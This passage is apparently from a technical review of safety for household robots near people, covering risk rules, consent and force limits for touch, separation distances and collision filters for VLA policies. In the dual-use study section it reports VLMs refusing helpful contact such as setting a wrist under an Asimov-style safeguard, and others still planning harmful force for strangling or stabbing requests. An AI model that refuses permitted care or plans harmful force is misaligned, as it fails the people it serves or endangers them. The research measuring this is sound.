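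Under this rule, a lifelike doll or a mannequin counts as a person until the robot can rule it out. A face on a television would count too, unless a depth sensor showed a flat screen. A dog doesn't count as a person but still benefits from the rule, which is a welcome side effect. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes animals in its proposed protection and notes that ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal-care robots, covers domestic animals where relevant.

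The robot also needs a way to end the presumption that a lump in the bed is a person, or it will never make the bed. Tsai and colleagues propose that a restriction should stay attached to an object until the robot has evidence about that same object. Their example is a cloth that a robot has used to wipe up paint. A "cleaned" entry in the task log isn't enough to let the robot wipe a pale chair with it, because someone may have interrupted the rinse. Likewise, if the family has two children and the robot sees one in the kitchen, the lump in the bed could still be the other. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing whether a robot's unnecessary caution fades once the uncertainty has gone.

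*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) replayed laser scans from the production of ten motors with workers nearby, and simulated a robot that stopped whenever anything came within 20 centimetres of its table. In the simulation, production took 23% longer. A home robot could lose more time, since people and pets move around more than workers at a bench, or less if it applied the rule only to things it couldn't identify. Taiwo and Ekechi favour safety margins that depend explicitly on uncertainty over fixed zones, because these margins shrink as perception improves.

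### Weights, rankings and limits

A robot that has identified a person still needs a rule for how much risk to that person it may accept. Suppose the robot is clearing a table where someone is sitting. Action A, reaching straight past the person's arm, earns 10 points of task reward and has a 2% chance of harmful contact. Action B, going round the table, takes longer and so earns 5 points, but has no chance of harmful contact.

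A weighted penalty subtracts something for risk. If $R$ is an action's reward, $r$ its chance of harmful contact and $W$ the penalty for such a contact, its value is $R-Wr$. The robot prefers A when

$$10-0.02\,W>5\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad W<250$$

A risk limit instead rules out any action whose chance of harm exceeds a set level, such as 0.1%, and the robot chooses the most rewarding action that remains. Under a strict ranking, the robot compares risks first and uses reward only to break ties. The robot would choose B under either rule, so a third action is needed to show how they differ. Suppose that in action C the robot asks the person to lean back and then slowly reaches past them, for 8 points and a 0.01% chance of harmful contact.

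| Rule | Choice between A and B | Choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 | A | A |
| Penalty of 1,000 | B | C |
| Penalty of 100,000 | B | B |
| Limit of 0.1% | B | C |
| Strict ranking | B | B |

Most people would probably want the robot to choose C. A penalty of 1,000 achieves this, but the protection depends on the size of the rewards. If a developer later tripled the reward for A to make the robot work faster, A would be worth $30-20=10$ points and C only 7.9. The robot would then go back to reaching past the person's arm, even though nobody had changed the penalty.

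The strict ranking avoids this weakness, but it rules out C because of a one-in-ten-thousand risk. If going round the table carried a one-in-a-million chance of harm and standing still carried none, the robot would stand still for as long as anyone was in the room.

This difficulty also arises in moral theories in which some duties outrank all ordinary benefits. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three ways to apply such a duty when an action might violate it. If any chance of a violation rules out an action, almost everything is forbidden. If only a certain violation rules it out, the duty almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. If the duty applies above some threshold of risk, two actions can each be permissible even though doing both is not.

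A natural fix for the strict ranking is to ignore small differences in risk, but this can make the robot's preferences circular. Suppose three actions have risks of 0%, 0.06% and 0.12% and rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the robot ignores any difference in risk below 0.1 percentage points. It prefers the second action to the first and the third to the second, because only the rewards count in those comparisons. Yet it prefers the first to the third, because a difference of 0.12 points is too large to ignore. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that strict priorities lead to problems of this general kind, including possible choice cycles and paralysis. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), however, argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

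Huemer's objection to thresholds has a practical form in robotics. Suppose the robot switches to a new action chunk every half second, and reaching past the person's arm takes 40 chunks. A total risk of 2% then comes to about 0.05% per chunk. Each chunk is below the 0.1% limit, so the robot carries out action A after all. If every chunk carried the full 0.1% risk, a robot choosing 7,200 chunks an hour would cause about seven harmful contacts an hour.

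The limit therefore has to cover a period of time or a whole task. Industrial failure targets already apply per hour. To estimate their own system's failure rate, Thumm and colleagues assume that a person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. The usual target is less than one dangerous failure per million hours, which allows each choice a risk of about 1.4 in ten billion if the robot makes 7,200 choices an hour. No existing person detector could support a claim that precise, so a home robot would need either a looser limit or physical features that make contact harmless.

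When a limit applies over a period of time, whether an action is acceptable depends on what the robot has already done. Huemer treats this as a paradox for a theory of right and wrong. For a machine it is closer to keeping a running total, and training methods that keep an expected measure of harm below a set limit do something similar. A robot with unused allowance might use it all on a single reckless reach at the end of the period, so a limit per action is still worth keeping alongside the hourly limit.

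A limit has one more gap. Below it, risk doesn't count at all, so the robot would accept a 0.09% chance of harm to gain a hundredth of a point. The sensible rule combines a limit with a penalty:

$$\text{choose the action with the highest } R-Wr \text{ among those with } r\le r_{\max}$$

With $W=1{,}000$ and $r_{\max}=0.1\%$, the robot chooses C, however large the reward for A. People get priority because no task reward can override the limit, but the robot can still work in the same room as them.

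### When touch is the task

The main objection to the proposal is that it treats contact as something to avoid, when many of the most valuable jobs for a robot require touching people. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) lists feeding, dressing, bathing, massage and ultrasound scanning, in all of which the person is mostly passive. Other examples are handing over a mug and helping someone up from the floor. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots built only to avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that working with them becomes impossible.

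Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, measured how a simple safeguard affects wanted and unwanted touch. They showed three VLMs a picture of a person and a robot arm, and asked what force and twist the arm should apply. Three requests were harmful (break a wrist, stab a man and strangle a neck) and three were helpful (set a dislocated wrist, make a surgical incision and massage a neck). To half of the 1,800 queries, they added Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to allow harm through inaction, and an instruction to output no force if it might break that law. The table shows how often the models produced a plan with substantial force.

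| Model | Harmful, no safeguard | Harmful, safeguard | Helpful, no safeguard | Helpful, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 84% | 27% | 75% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% | 32% | 44% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 0% | 31% | 18% |
| Average | 53% | 19% | 50% | 38% |

The safeguard reduced both harmful and helpful contact. In a second experiment, on how hard to grip a wrist or neck, it cut harmful grasps from 67% to 1.7% and helpful ones from 91% to 45%. Some of the blocked grasps were gentle checks of a swollen wrist or neck for fractures.

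Xie and colleagues conclude that safeguards of this kind can interfere with useful abilities. The averages support that, but individual models' results suggest the trade-off isn't fixed. GPT-4.1 Mini kept all its helpful grasps. Since 1.7% is one grasp in 60 queries, it also produced at most one harmful grasp in 20, down from 20 in 20. In the force-planning test, its rate of helpful contact fell by only three percentage points, while its rate of harmful contact fell by 57. A model can apparently tell a massage from a strangling and act on the difference, but not reliably, since more than a quarter of its harmful plans still got past the safeguard.

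These models date from early 2025, and no robot carried out their plans. A plan counted as helpful if it included enough force, whether or not it would have set the wrist. The experiment therefore measures whether the models will plan to touch a person, and a robot following such a plan could still treat the injury badly.

The full set of tasks in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, a September 2026 study, requires a robot to touch, push or scrub the forearm, upper arm or abdomen of a simulated person with soft tissue and movable joints. The main problem was π0.5's competence. In 140 runs, it never touched the correct part of the body, making no contact in 106 runs and touching the wrong part in 30. It had not been trained to bathe people, so the result shows how a general household model handles care work unprepared, not what a trained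 one could do.

The benchmark also limits the force on each body region to 35% of the force at which people start to feel pain. The limit is 35 newtons for the forearm and upper arm, and 21 for the abdomen. A hand-written controller, which used a language model to choose among prepared movements, completed 72.9% of its runs, but only 56.4% without exceeding a force limit. Setting the limits at 35% is a judgement call. The 56.4% figure would have been 35.0% with limits at 20% of the pain threshold, and 72.1% with limits at the full threshold.

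A third system, VoxPoser, never failed a run by pressing too hard, and its typical peak force was only 1.5 newtons. But it completed only 27.9% of its runs, and most of its failures came from making too little progress. It touched the forearm in 57 of 60 attempts but finished washing it in 20, so in most attempts it made harmless contact with the patient without providing the care.

Touch sensors may help with both problems. In *Uni-VLaT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a humanoid with a pressure-sensing garment and sleeves and trained VLA models on five tasks, one of which was to walk up to a person, hug them gently and let go. A hug counted as a success only if the robot released both arms after the person pulled away and made no unsafe contact. The robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials without touch sensing and 16 of 20 with it. The difference could be chance, although touch sensing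 also improved the other four tasks. The success rate doesn't separate unsafe hugs from incomplete ones. Even so, the experiment shows a VLA model making deliberate, whole-body contact with people, which a ban on contact would have prevented.

### Permission to touch

Defenders of the proposal can reply that the thing to protect is the person's safety and consent, not an empty space around them. Touch would be allowed when the person wants it, in the right place and with no more than a safe force. For a contact with body region $b$ of a person $u$, with peak force $F$ and duration $t$, during a request $q$, the robot would need all of the following:

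$$b\in B_q,\qquad F\le F_{\max}(b,u),\qquad t\le T_q,\qquad u\text{ has agreed and has not withdrawn}$$

Here $B_q$ is the set of regions the request covers and $T_q$ is the longest contact it justifies.

Each condition rules out some contact that the others would allow. When π0.5 touched the wrong part of the body, its typical peak force was 15.4 newtons, which is within all three of the benchmark's force limits. A rule based on force alone would have allowed most of those contacts. Time matters because one of the harmful requests in the dual-use study was to suffocate someone gradually, and a grip on the neck can do that without much force. The massage and the strangling involve the same region, so only force, time and the request distinguish them.

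Setting a dislocated wrist is a harder case, because it may take more force than any ordinary limit would allow. A limit high enough for that job would be too high for washing an arm, so a household robot should leave the wrist to a doctor. A force limit therefore allows everyday care but still blocks some helpful actions.

The force limit also needs to vary with the person. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of contact near a premature baby's head, which calls for evidence specific to that baby's vulnerability. They express the remaining margin as

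$$\rho_F=1-\frac{F}{F_{\max}}$$

so that a positive value means the contact is within the limit. A push of 19.5 newtons, about the hand-written controller's typical peak, has a margin of 0.44 on the forearm and only 0.07 on the abdomen. Because a robot has to predict the margin before it moves, they suggest using a cautious estimate that the true margin falls below in at most a small share $\alpha$ of trials. If even the cautious estimate is positive, the robot may act, and otherwise it must fall back on something safer. This is a risk limit again, applied to excessive force where the earlier one applied to contact. It covers only blunt contact. Blades, pinching and heat need rules of their own.

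Engineers can make the limit easier to keep by making the robot softer. In *CHIP*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) note that humanoid controllers trained only to follow a set motion tend to be stiff, because they resist any push that moves them off course. Their controller makes the hands behave like springs, with a stiffness that can be set for each task. In one of the softer settings they tested, each newton moves the hand about two centimetres, so a hand that aimed ten centimetres too deep into someone's abdomen would press with roughly five newtons, a quarter of the benchmark's limit. When nothing pushed on the hands, they followed their targets about as accurately as in the stiff setting. Thumm and colleagues describe a related method, which permits contact as long as the robot's kinetic energy is too low to cause pain or injury.

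Checking the region is harder. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) uses a VLM to sort possible contacts between two bodies into essential, unnecessary and to be avoided. In a high-five, palm against palm is essential, while a hand hitting a head is to be avoided. The prompt includes a warning that body parts often come close without meaningful contact. This method is a promising way to draw up the list $B_q$ in advance, but monitoring contact as it happens would need force and touch sensors, because VLMs were unreliable at recognising contact in the collision tests by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Uni-VLaT*).

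Consent is the least developed condition. In the hugging trials, the robot received a text instruction that did not establish that the person to be hugged had agreed. A VLA model receives the same words whether a nurse, a relative or the person in the bed asks it to wash that person's arm. Tsai and colleagues propose giving the model separate inputs for the task and the protection, with a record of who set the protection and who may change it. A guest could then ask the robot to fetch things but could not lift the homeowner's ban on entering a room.

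A person should normally have the authority to decide whether a robot touches them. They can use it only if they know a touch is coming, and *Mirror Skin* (2025) proposes displaying the intended touch on the robot's own skin. Withdrawing consent has to be easier than giving it. Pulling away should be enough to end contact, as it was in the hugging trials, without the robot having to understand a sentence first. Babies, people with advanced dementia and unconscious people can't consent in advance, so someone else has to decide for them, and robot designers can't settle who that should be.

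### When holding back does harm

Stopping a robot isn't always safe. In an experiment described by Tsai and colleagues, an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but it tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by only 5.3 degrees. With hot soup and a child nearby, the extra 0.14 seconds could prevent a scald, but it could also cause a collision if the robot began to brake too late. The problem is starker when a robot is helping someone out of a chair. If it let go because a second person had walked in, the first might fall.

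The threshold for treating something as a person was based on the assumption that stopping only loses a little time. When stopping could also lead to harm, the robot has to weigh that risk against the risks of acting. Suppose someone is slumping towards a hot stove. If the robot stays back, there is a 50% chance of a burn, and if it steadies the person, there is a 5% chance of a bruise. A robot that puts avoiding contact first would stay back, while one that puts avoiding injury first would steady the person. A 0.1% limit on the chance of injury would rule out both options, so the robot would also need a rule to choose the least harmful action when none is within the limit.

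The prompt that Xie and colleagues used included the part of Asimov's law that forbids allowing harm through inaction. Even so, plans to set the patient's dislocated wrist fell from 67% to 53%. The prompt's wording probably contributed, because it told the models to provide no force whenever they might be breaking the law, so they had to refuse even when refusing would cause harm.

But a strong duty to intervene would also be dangerous. An elderly man walking towards the stairs has some chance of falling, and a robot ordered to prevent all harm might hold him back against his will. Consent should therefore limit rescue as well. The robot could touch someone without being asked only when serious harm is imminent and they can't respond. Otherwise it would speak or call for help. It would also have to estimate its chance of success realistically. The 5% chance of a bruise assumes the robot can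 steady a falling person, and a model that couldn't find a forearm in 60 attempts should instead call someone who can do that.

### When two people are at risk

Giving people priority over tasks doesn't settle how to weigh one person's risk against another's. Suppose a robot is carrying a heavy tray through a narrow kitchen, with a person on each side. If it goes down the middle, each person faces a 0.08% chance of harm. If it keeps to the left, the person on the left faces 0.12% and the person on the right faces none. Minimising the total risk favours keeping left, at 0.12% against 0.16%, but a limit of 0.1% per person rules that out and allows the middle.

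There is a good case for applying the limit to each person first and using the total only to choose among the remaining actions. Otherwise the robot could repeatedly put the same person at risk, such as a carer who always stands beside the bed, because that was efficient. A limit per person will sometimes rule out every path, and then the robot can wait or ask someone to move. In an emergency it can't do either, and has to choose the action with the least total harm.

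People's wishes can also conflict. If a daughter asks the robot to wash her father and he pushes the sponge away, his refusal should count for more than her request, because it is his body. If he asks the robot to hand him a pan of boiling water over a toddler's head, his consent covers the risk to himself but not the risk to the child.

Any such comparison will also be unfair if the robot detects some people less reliably than others. Detectors miss children more often than adults, so a robot that adds up the risk to everyone it has detected will tend to undercount the risk to children. It may steer towards a child in a kitchen because it hasn't detected anyone on that side of the room.

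## Enforcing the priority while the robot is moving

A limit on acceptable risk protects people only if something enforces it while the robot moves. Someone may step into the robot's path when it is halfway through an action chunk, and the robot then has to stop, slow down or go round them, whatever the policy proposed. How early it must react depends on how fast the robot and the person are moving and how long the robot takes to detect them.

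### How much room a robot needs to stop

Factories use a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops as a person gets closer. The smallest gap that still lets the robot stop before contact is the protective separation distance. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with workers, builds it from six terms, as *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* sets out:

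$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person can move before the robot is at rest.
- $S_r$ is how far the robot moves while its safety system is still reacting.
- $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking.
- $C$ is how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

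Speed and separation monitoring is now part of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, whose second edition came out in February 2025. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, reports that the new edition absorbed the content of ISO/TS 15066, and the contents list published by ISO (2025) shows the method in its own clause, 5.14.5. ISO's product page still lists the older document as a complement. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 revision as refining the calculation, so a manufacturer should take the exact terms from the new edition.

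Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, the worst-case walking speed in the factory standards. The robot moves towards them at 0.5 m/s and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.075 metres to brake. The last three terms add up to 0.2 metres. If the safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the distance is

$$1.6\,(0.1+0.3)+0.5\times0.1+0.075+0.2\approx0.97\text{ m}$$

If the robot carries out a one-second action chunk without looking again, a person who appears just after the last image gets no response until the chunk ends. Increasing the reaction time from a tenth of a second to one second triples the distance, with everything else unchanged.

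| Time before the robot reacts | Protective separation distance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.97 m |
| 0.5 s (a common interval between chunks for π0.7) | 1.81 m |
| 1.0 s (a full chunk) | 2.86 m |
| 1.25 s (π0.7's longest interval, on the heaviest arms) | 3.38 m |

Each extra tenth of a second adds 21 centimetres, 16 of them from the person's walking. A robot that needs almost three metres of clear space can't share an ordinary kitchen with anyone. Something therefore has to check for people while each chunk is running, however well the policy chooses them.

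The required distance also grows with the robot's speed. With the same braking force, a robot moving at 1 m/s takes twice as long to stop and travels four times as far while braking, which raises the distance from 0.97 metres to 1.72. Slowing down shortens it, but the formula gives 0.36 metres even for a robot that is barely moving, because the person keeps walking during the reaction time and the allowances still apply. A robot can't hand someone a mug from that far away, so at closer range it has to rely on limiting the force of any contact, which the 2025 edition covers in a separate clause.

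Bajrami and colleagues describe how these distances limit productivity. A large protected zone lets the robot work fast, but people passing by often cross its edge, and each intrusion stops the robot. A small zone causes fewer stops but forces the robot to work more slowly. The group used a camera to record where workers stood, then proposed reducing the safety distance in one factory cell from 1.74 to 1.44 metres. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells they studied.

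### Changing an action as little as possible

Stopping is a crude response when a small detour would do. A control barrier function is a mathematical tool for finding the detour. An engineer defines a safety margin $h$, such as the distance between the gripper and an obstacle, so that $h\ge0$ means safe. The filter then lets the margin shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

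Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of the margin and $\alpha$ sets how strict the rule is. If $\alpha$ is 10 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is ten centimetres away, and at up to 0.1 m/s when it is one centimetre away. The permitted speed approaches zero as the margin does, so the gripper never crosses the boundary.

Many actions satisfy this condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the policy wanted:

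$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u\lVert u-u_{\text{VLA}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

For a still obstacle and a gripper that only changes position, the answer has a simple form. Let $n$ be the direction pointing straight away from the obstacle. Then

$$u_{\text{safe}}=u_{\text{VLA}}+\max\{0,\,-\alpha h-n\cdot u_{\text{VLA}}\}\,n$$

The filter removes only the excess speed towards the obstacle and leaves sideways motion unchanged. If the gripper is two centimetres from the obstacle and moving straight towards it at 0.5 m/s, the filter slows it to 0.2 m/s.

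A filter tuned for still objects such as jars can satisfy its condition and still leave a person far too little room, because the person's own movement also shrinks the margin. With $\alpha=10$, a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s can come within five centimetres of a still obstacle before the filter intervenes. Someone walking towards the gripper at 1.6 m/s covers that distance in about 0.03 seconds. If the condition includes the person's speed, the gripper has to start slowing at 21 centimetres and start backing away at 16. Even those figures assume instant reactions and braking, whereas the protective separation distance allows for the time both take.

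### Four filters, all tested on objects

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) adds a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, to π0.5. At the start of an episode, a VLM uses the scene and the instruction to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, depth measurements locate its surface, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper, and the margin $h$ is the distance between the two. Correcting an action takes about a third of a millisecond, so the filter barely slows the robot.

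The group tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated episodes with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path. π0.5 avoided a collision in 17.1% of episodes without the filter and 68.9% with it. When the gripper could change position but not tilt, the avoidance rate rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. Overall task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5% with full movement, partly because the robot knocked fewer obstacles into its own way. But in the suite with the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. After a detour, the arm may be in a position that was rare in training, and the policy can then behave erratically.

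Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle, but the proof assumes that the VLM named the right object and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both the object and the gripper. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to cases where those assumptions failed, and some to the rest of the arm, which the filter ignores. These assumptions would be harder to meet if the obstacle were a person. To clean up its measurements, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre and then keeps only the largest cluster. That works for a milk carton, but with a person, the discarded points could be an outstretched hand, which is often the part closest to the gripper.

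AEGIS also fixes the obstacle's position at the start, so it can't respond to anything that moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a filter called KNOWS, which updates its obstacles at every control step, 20 times a second. KNOWS tracks the objects in the scene and treats all of them as obstacles except the one the policy is reaching for. It identifies that object using an attention head, a component of π0.5 that gives some parts of the image more weight than others. Park and colleagues found a head that reliably concentrates on the object the arm is about to approach.

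In tests where an obstacle moved into the arm's way mid-episode, the robot collided in 27% of episodes with KNOWS, 71% with a filter that used only the obstacle's starting position, and 76% with no filter, averaged over four sets of tasks. When obstacles stayed still, the starting-position filter had fewer collisions than KNOWS (21% against 27%), helped by exact positions from the simulator.

Agarwal's multi-link filter protects more of the arm by placing five ellipsoids over the gripper, wrist and forearm, though it leaves the elbow and upper arm uncovered. It follows one moving object by tracking how the object's pixels shift from image to image. In simulation, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of episodes to 27.3%, and the share of episodes with a completed task and no collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. On a small real arm, with someone moving the obstacle by hand, the arm touched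 it in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without. With still obstacles, covering the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced collisions to 25.2%, from 31.3% with the gripper alone.

The moving obstacles in Agarwal's simulations travelled at five centimetres a second, and a person walks about 32 times as fast. The filter updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second, and a walking person covers 40 centimetres between updates. In a separate test, moving an obstacle five centimetres from its recorded position removed almost three-quarters of the filter's benefit. The tracking also assumes that the object stays at the same height and keeps its shape, which isn't true of a person who bends down or reaches out.

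*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the equation with a second, smaller network. The network receives the path π0.5 proposes, the state of the arm, and the position and size of each obstacle, and outputs the actual movement. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the task and staying near the proposed path, and penalises collisions. Unlike the other filters, it can learn to wait for an obstacle to pass and then continue.

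Across six simulated settings, the robot using VLA-Stem finished the task without a collision in 52.8% of episodes, compared with 23.7% for a version of AEGIS given the same exact obstacle positions. Most of that gain came from finishing more tasks. Collisions fell only from 29% to 21%, and when the robot had to pick up a cube among moving obstacles, VLA-Stem collided slightly more often than AEGIS. VLA-Stem also has no proof of safety. On a real arm, it reduced collisions from 73–100% of trials to 20–40%, but the camera located obstacles using printed markers, which people at home won't be wearing.

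| Filter | Obstacles in the test | Source of obstacle positions | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | One still object | VLM, detector and depth | 82.9% | 31.1% |
| KNOWS | Objects, one of them moving | Object tracker and depth | 76.3% | 26.9% |
| Multi-link | One object, usually moving | VLM, detector, depth and pixel tracking | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| VLA-Stem | Still and moving objects | Exact positions from the simulator | 74.2% | 20.9% |

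All the figures in the table are for π0.5 in simulation. The tests differ too much to rank the filters, but each filter removes more than half of the collisions and still leaves a collision in roughly one of every three to five episodes. That is a large improvement when the obstacle is an object such as a jar. None of the four studies tested whether a filter protects a person, and the remaining rate is far too high for a forearm, even allowing for the test designers having deliberately put the obstacles in the way.

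The filters also respond differently when no action satisfies the safety condition. KNOWS stops the arm, while the multi-link filter carries out the policy's original action and logs the event. Running the unsafe action may be acceptable in an experiment with bottles, but a filter that protects people would need a safer response.

### When the filter exempts the target

KNOWS has to exempt the policy's target from its list of obstacles, because a robot told to pick up a mug can't do so if it treats the mug as an obstacle. If the policy mistakes someone's hand for the mug, though, the hand becomes the target. Park and colleagues didn't test this case, but the result follows from their design. KNOWS scores each tracked object by the attention it receives per unit of visible area, and exempts the highest scorer if its lead is large enough, regardless of what the object is. If the tracker included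 people and a hand scored highest by a large enough margin, the filter would exempt the hand and let the gripper close on it.

As built, KNOWS would probably never put a person on the list, because its tracker was trained to outline only objects that a robot can manipulate.

The group also compared attention in 44 successful episodes and 36 failed ones, and the result adds to the concern. Attention on the correct target early in an episode predicted success well. A randomly chosen successful episode would score higher than a randomly chosen failed one 89% of the time. The attention signal is therefore weakest in the episodes where the policy is going wrong, which is when a person most needs the filter to work. KNOWS partly guards against this by exempting nothing when the lead is small, which helps if the policy's attention is scattered but not if it is firmly on the wrong thing.

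The other filters fail differently. AEGIS and the multi-link filter protect only the object that the VLM names, so they protect a person whom the policy mistakes for its target only if the VLM happens to name that person. In 6 of 624 episodes, the VLM's wording led Agarwal's filter to guard the wrong object. VLA-Stem would include the hand in its list if someone supplied the hand's position, but the network would then have to balance a penalty for touching the hand against a reward for following a path that leads straight to it.

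The remedy for KNOWS is a rule that never exempts a person, whatever the policy is attending to. The robot would need a person detector that doesn't depend on the policy's attention, and any wanted contact would have to pass the tests of region, force, time and consent instead. The rule makes it harder to take a mug from someone's hand, because an ellipsoid around the fingers will usually overlap the mug. The robot could hold its gripper open just outside the protected region and let the person put the mug into it.

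### Putting bounds on where a person may be

A filter that protects people has to allow for uncertainty about where their limbs are and where they will be by the time the robot stops. Thumm and colleagues built a system that does this (April 2026, later revised). Two cameras locate 13 joints on a person's body, and a network uses the last two seconds of movement to predict where each joint will be over the next 0.4 seconds and how uncertain each prediction is.

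Networks often misjudge their own uncertainty, so the group corrects the estimates with a method called conformal prediction. For each joint in a set of recordings that the network hasn't trained on, they compare the actual error with the predicted uncertainty:

$$A=\frac{\lVert p-\hat p\rVert}{\sigma}$$

Here $p$ is the joint's true position, $\hat p$ the predicted one, and $\sigma$ the predicted spread in the most uncertain direction. They then find the value $a$ that 99.99% of these scores don't exceed, and draw a sphere of radius $a\sigma$ around every new prediction. If the network tends to be overconfident, the scores are large, which makes $a$ and the spheres larger. As long as new movements resemble the recorded ones, each sphere should contain the joint at least 99.99% of the time.

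The robot uses the spheres to check its own plans, which it did 250 times a second in the group's simulations. Before each small movement, it plans a path that makes the movement and then brings the arm to a complete stop. It makes the movement only if no part of that path could touch the space the person might occupy. Otherwise it follows the stopping path it last approved. The robot therefore always has a safe way to stop, provided the predictions hold. A VLA model's action chunk would suit this check well because it is already a short, known path.

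The usual factory assumption is that any body part may move in any direction at 2 m/s, so a person's possible positions fill a large space. Thumm and colleagues' spheres had a median volume 7.6 times smaller, which lets the arm work closer to someone without stopping. When they used the network's estimates without correction, dangerous failures became about 17,000 times as frequent.

They calculated the failure rate in two stages. First, in 1.3% of predictions, at least one joint strayed outside its sphere. Most of these errors are harmless because the arm is somewhere else, so they placed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot 265 billion times. In four cases, the robot would have hit the person despite passing its own check. With 900,000 checks an hour, the estimated rate of dangerous failures per hour is

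$$900{,}000\times0.013\times\frac{4}{2.65\times10^{11}}\approx1.8\times10^{-7}$$

Allowing for statistical uncertainty raises this to $9.5\times10^{-7}$, just under the common industrial target of one per million hours. This system is the only one here that comes near the target, and its figure includes errors in locating the person, which an ordinary hardware failure rate does not.

However, the figure depends heavily on the test conditions. All the test movements came from one person, and the group removed any in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s, a speed that someone snatching a cup could easily exceed. The joints fell outside their spheres 0.016% of the time, not the intended 0.01%, which suggests that people's movements differ enough to make the method less reliable. The system also assumes that exactly one person is always present. Thumm and colleagues leave people entering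 and leaving the workspace to future work, although this is the main difficulty in a home.

When an input looks unlike the training data, the system falls back on its earlier prediction, which the 99.99% guarantee doesn't strictly cover. With these fallbacks, it had a valid prediction about three-quarters of the time. In trials, a real robot arm always stopped completely before the operator could reach it, although Thumm and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran.

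### Detecting danger is not enough to choose a safe action

Some designs instead have the policy propose several action chunks and a second model pick the safest. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested how good that second model has to be. The robot drew up to 16 chunks from the policy and simulated what each would do. The predictions were perfect because the test ran in the same simulator that made them. On one set of long tasks, the share of π0.5's episodes without a safety violation, such as pushing the wrong object or pressing too hard, rose from 70.5% to 94.0%.

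Bolla then replaced the simulator with learned safety critics, networks that estimate the chance that an action will break a safety rule. Given a dangerous case and a safe case from different moments, the best critics scored the dangerous one higher 86% of the time. But given a dangerous action and a safe action at the same moment, they scored the dangerous one higher only 55–56% of the time, barely better than chance.

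The gap arose because the critics had mostly learned to recognize dangerous situations, such as a gripper close to a full shelf, and not which movements would make them safe. One critic received only the state of the scene, without the proposed action, and it detected danger as well as any of the others. A developer who reported only the 86% would mislead readers about how well the robot could choose safe movements.

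Better choices also need very accurate measurements. A typical error of three millimetres in the objects' positions removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. This is partly because the test counted a five-millimetre nudge to the wrong object as a violation. A robot working near people would use wider margins, but it also couldn't predict where someone's hand will be to within three millimetres.

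In over 40% of the cases where π0.5's first proposal was unsafe, all 64 alternatives were unsafe too. Bolla therefore gave the robot two simple fallback movements, lifting the gripper straight up or lifting it while moving away from the nearest object. Trying these whenever the first proposal looked unsafe, without ranking any alternatives, recovered most of the gain. The experiments involved only objects, and lifting isn't always safe if someone is leaning over the table. Even so, the result supports a simple design for protecting people, in which the robot detects the danger and then switches to a movement that engineers have checked in advance. Song and colleagues' operators taught their robots to do much the same thing by always pulling back.

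### A separate system that can stop the robot

The fallback still depends on detecting the person, as Taiwo and Ekechi's stopping rules did. If the filter and the policy use the same cameras and the same detector, they will tend to miss the same people. The chance that both layers fail is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{policy misses})\times P(\text{safety system misses}\mid\text{policy misses})$$

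Running the second layer on separate software helps much less than ensuring that it fails for different reasons than the policy does. Suppose each layer misses 1% of the people who approach. If their errors are unrelated, both miss one person in 10,000. If they share a detector, both miss the same one in 100, and the second layer adds nothing. If half of the policy's misses have a cause that defeats both layers, such as a blanket covering the person, both miss about one person in 200.

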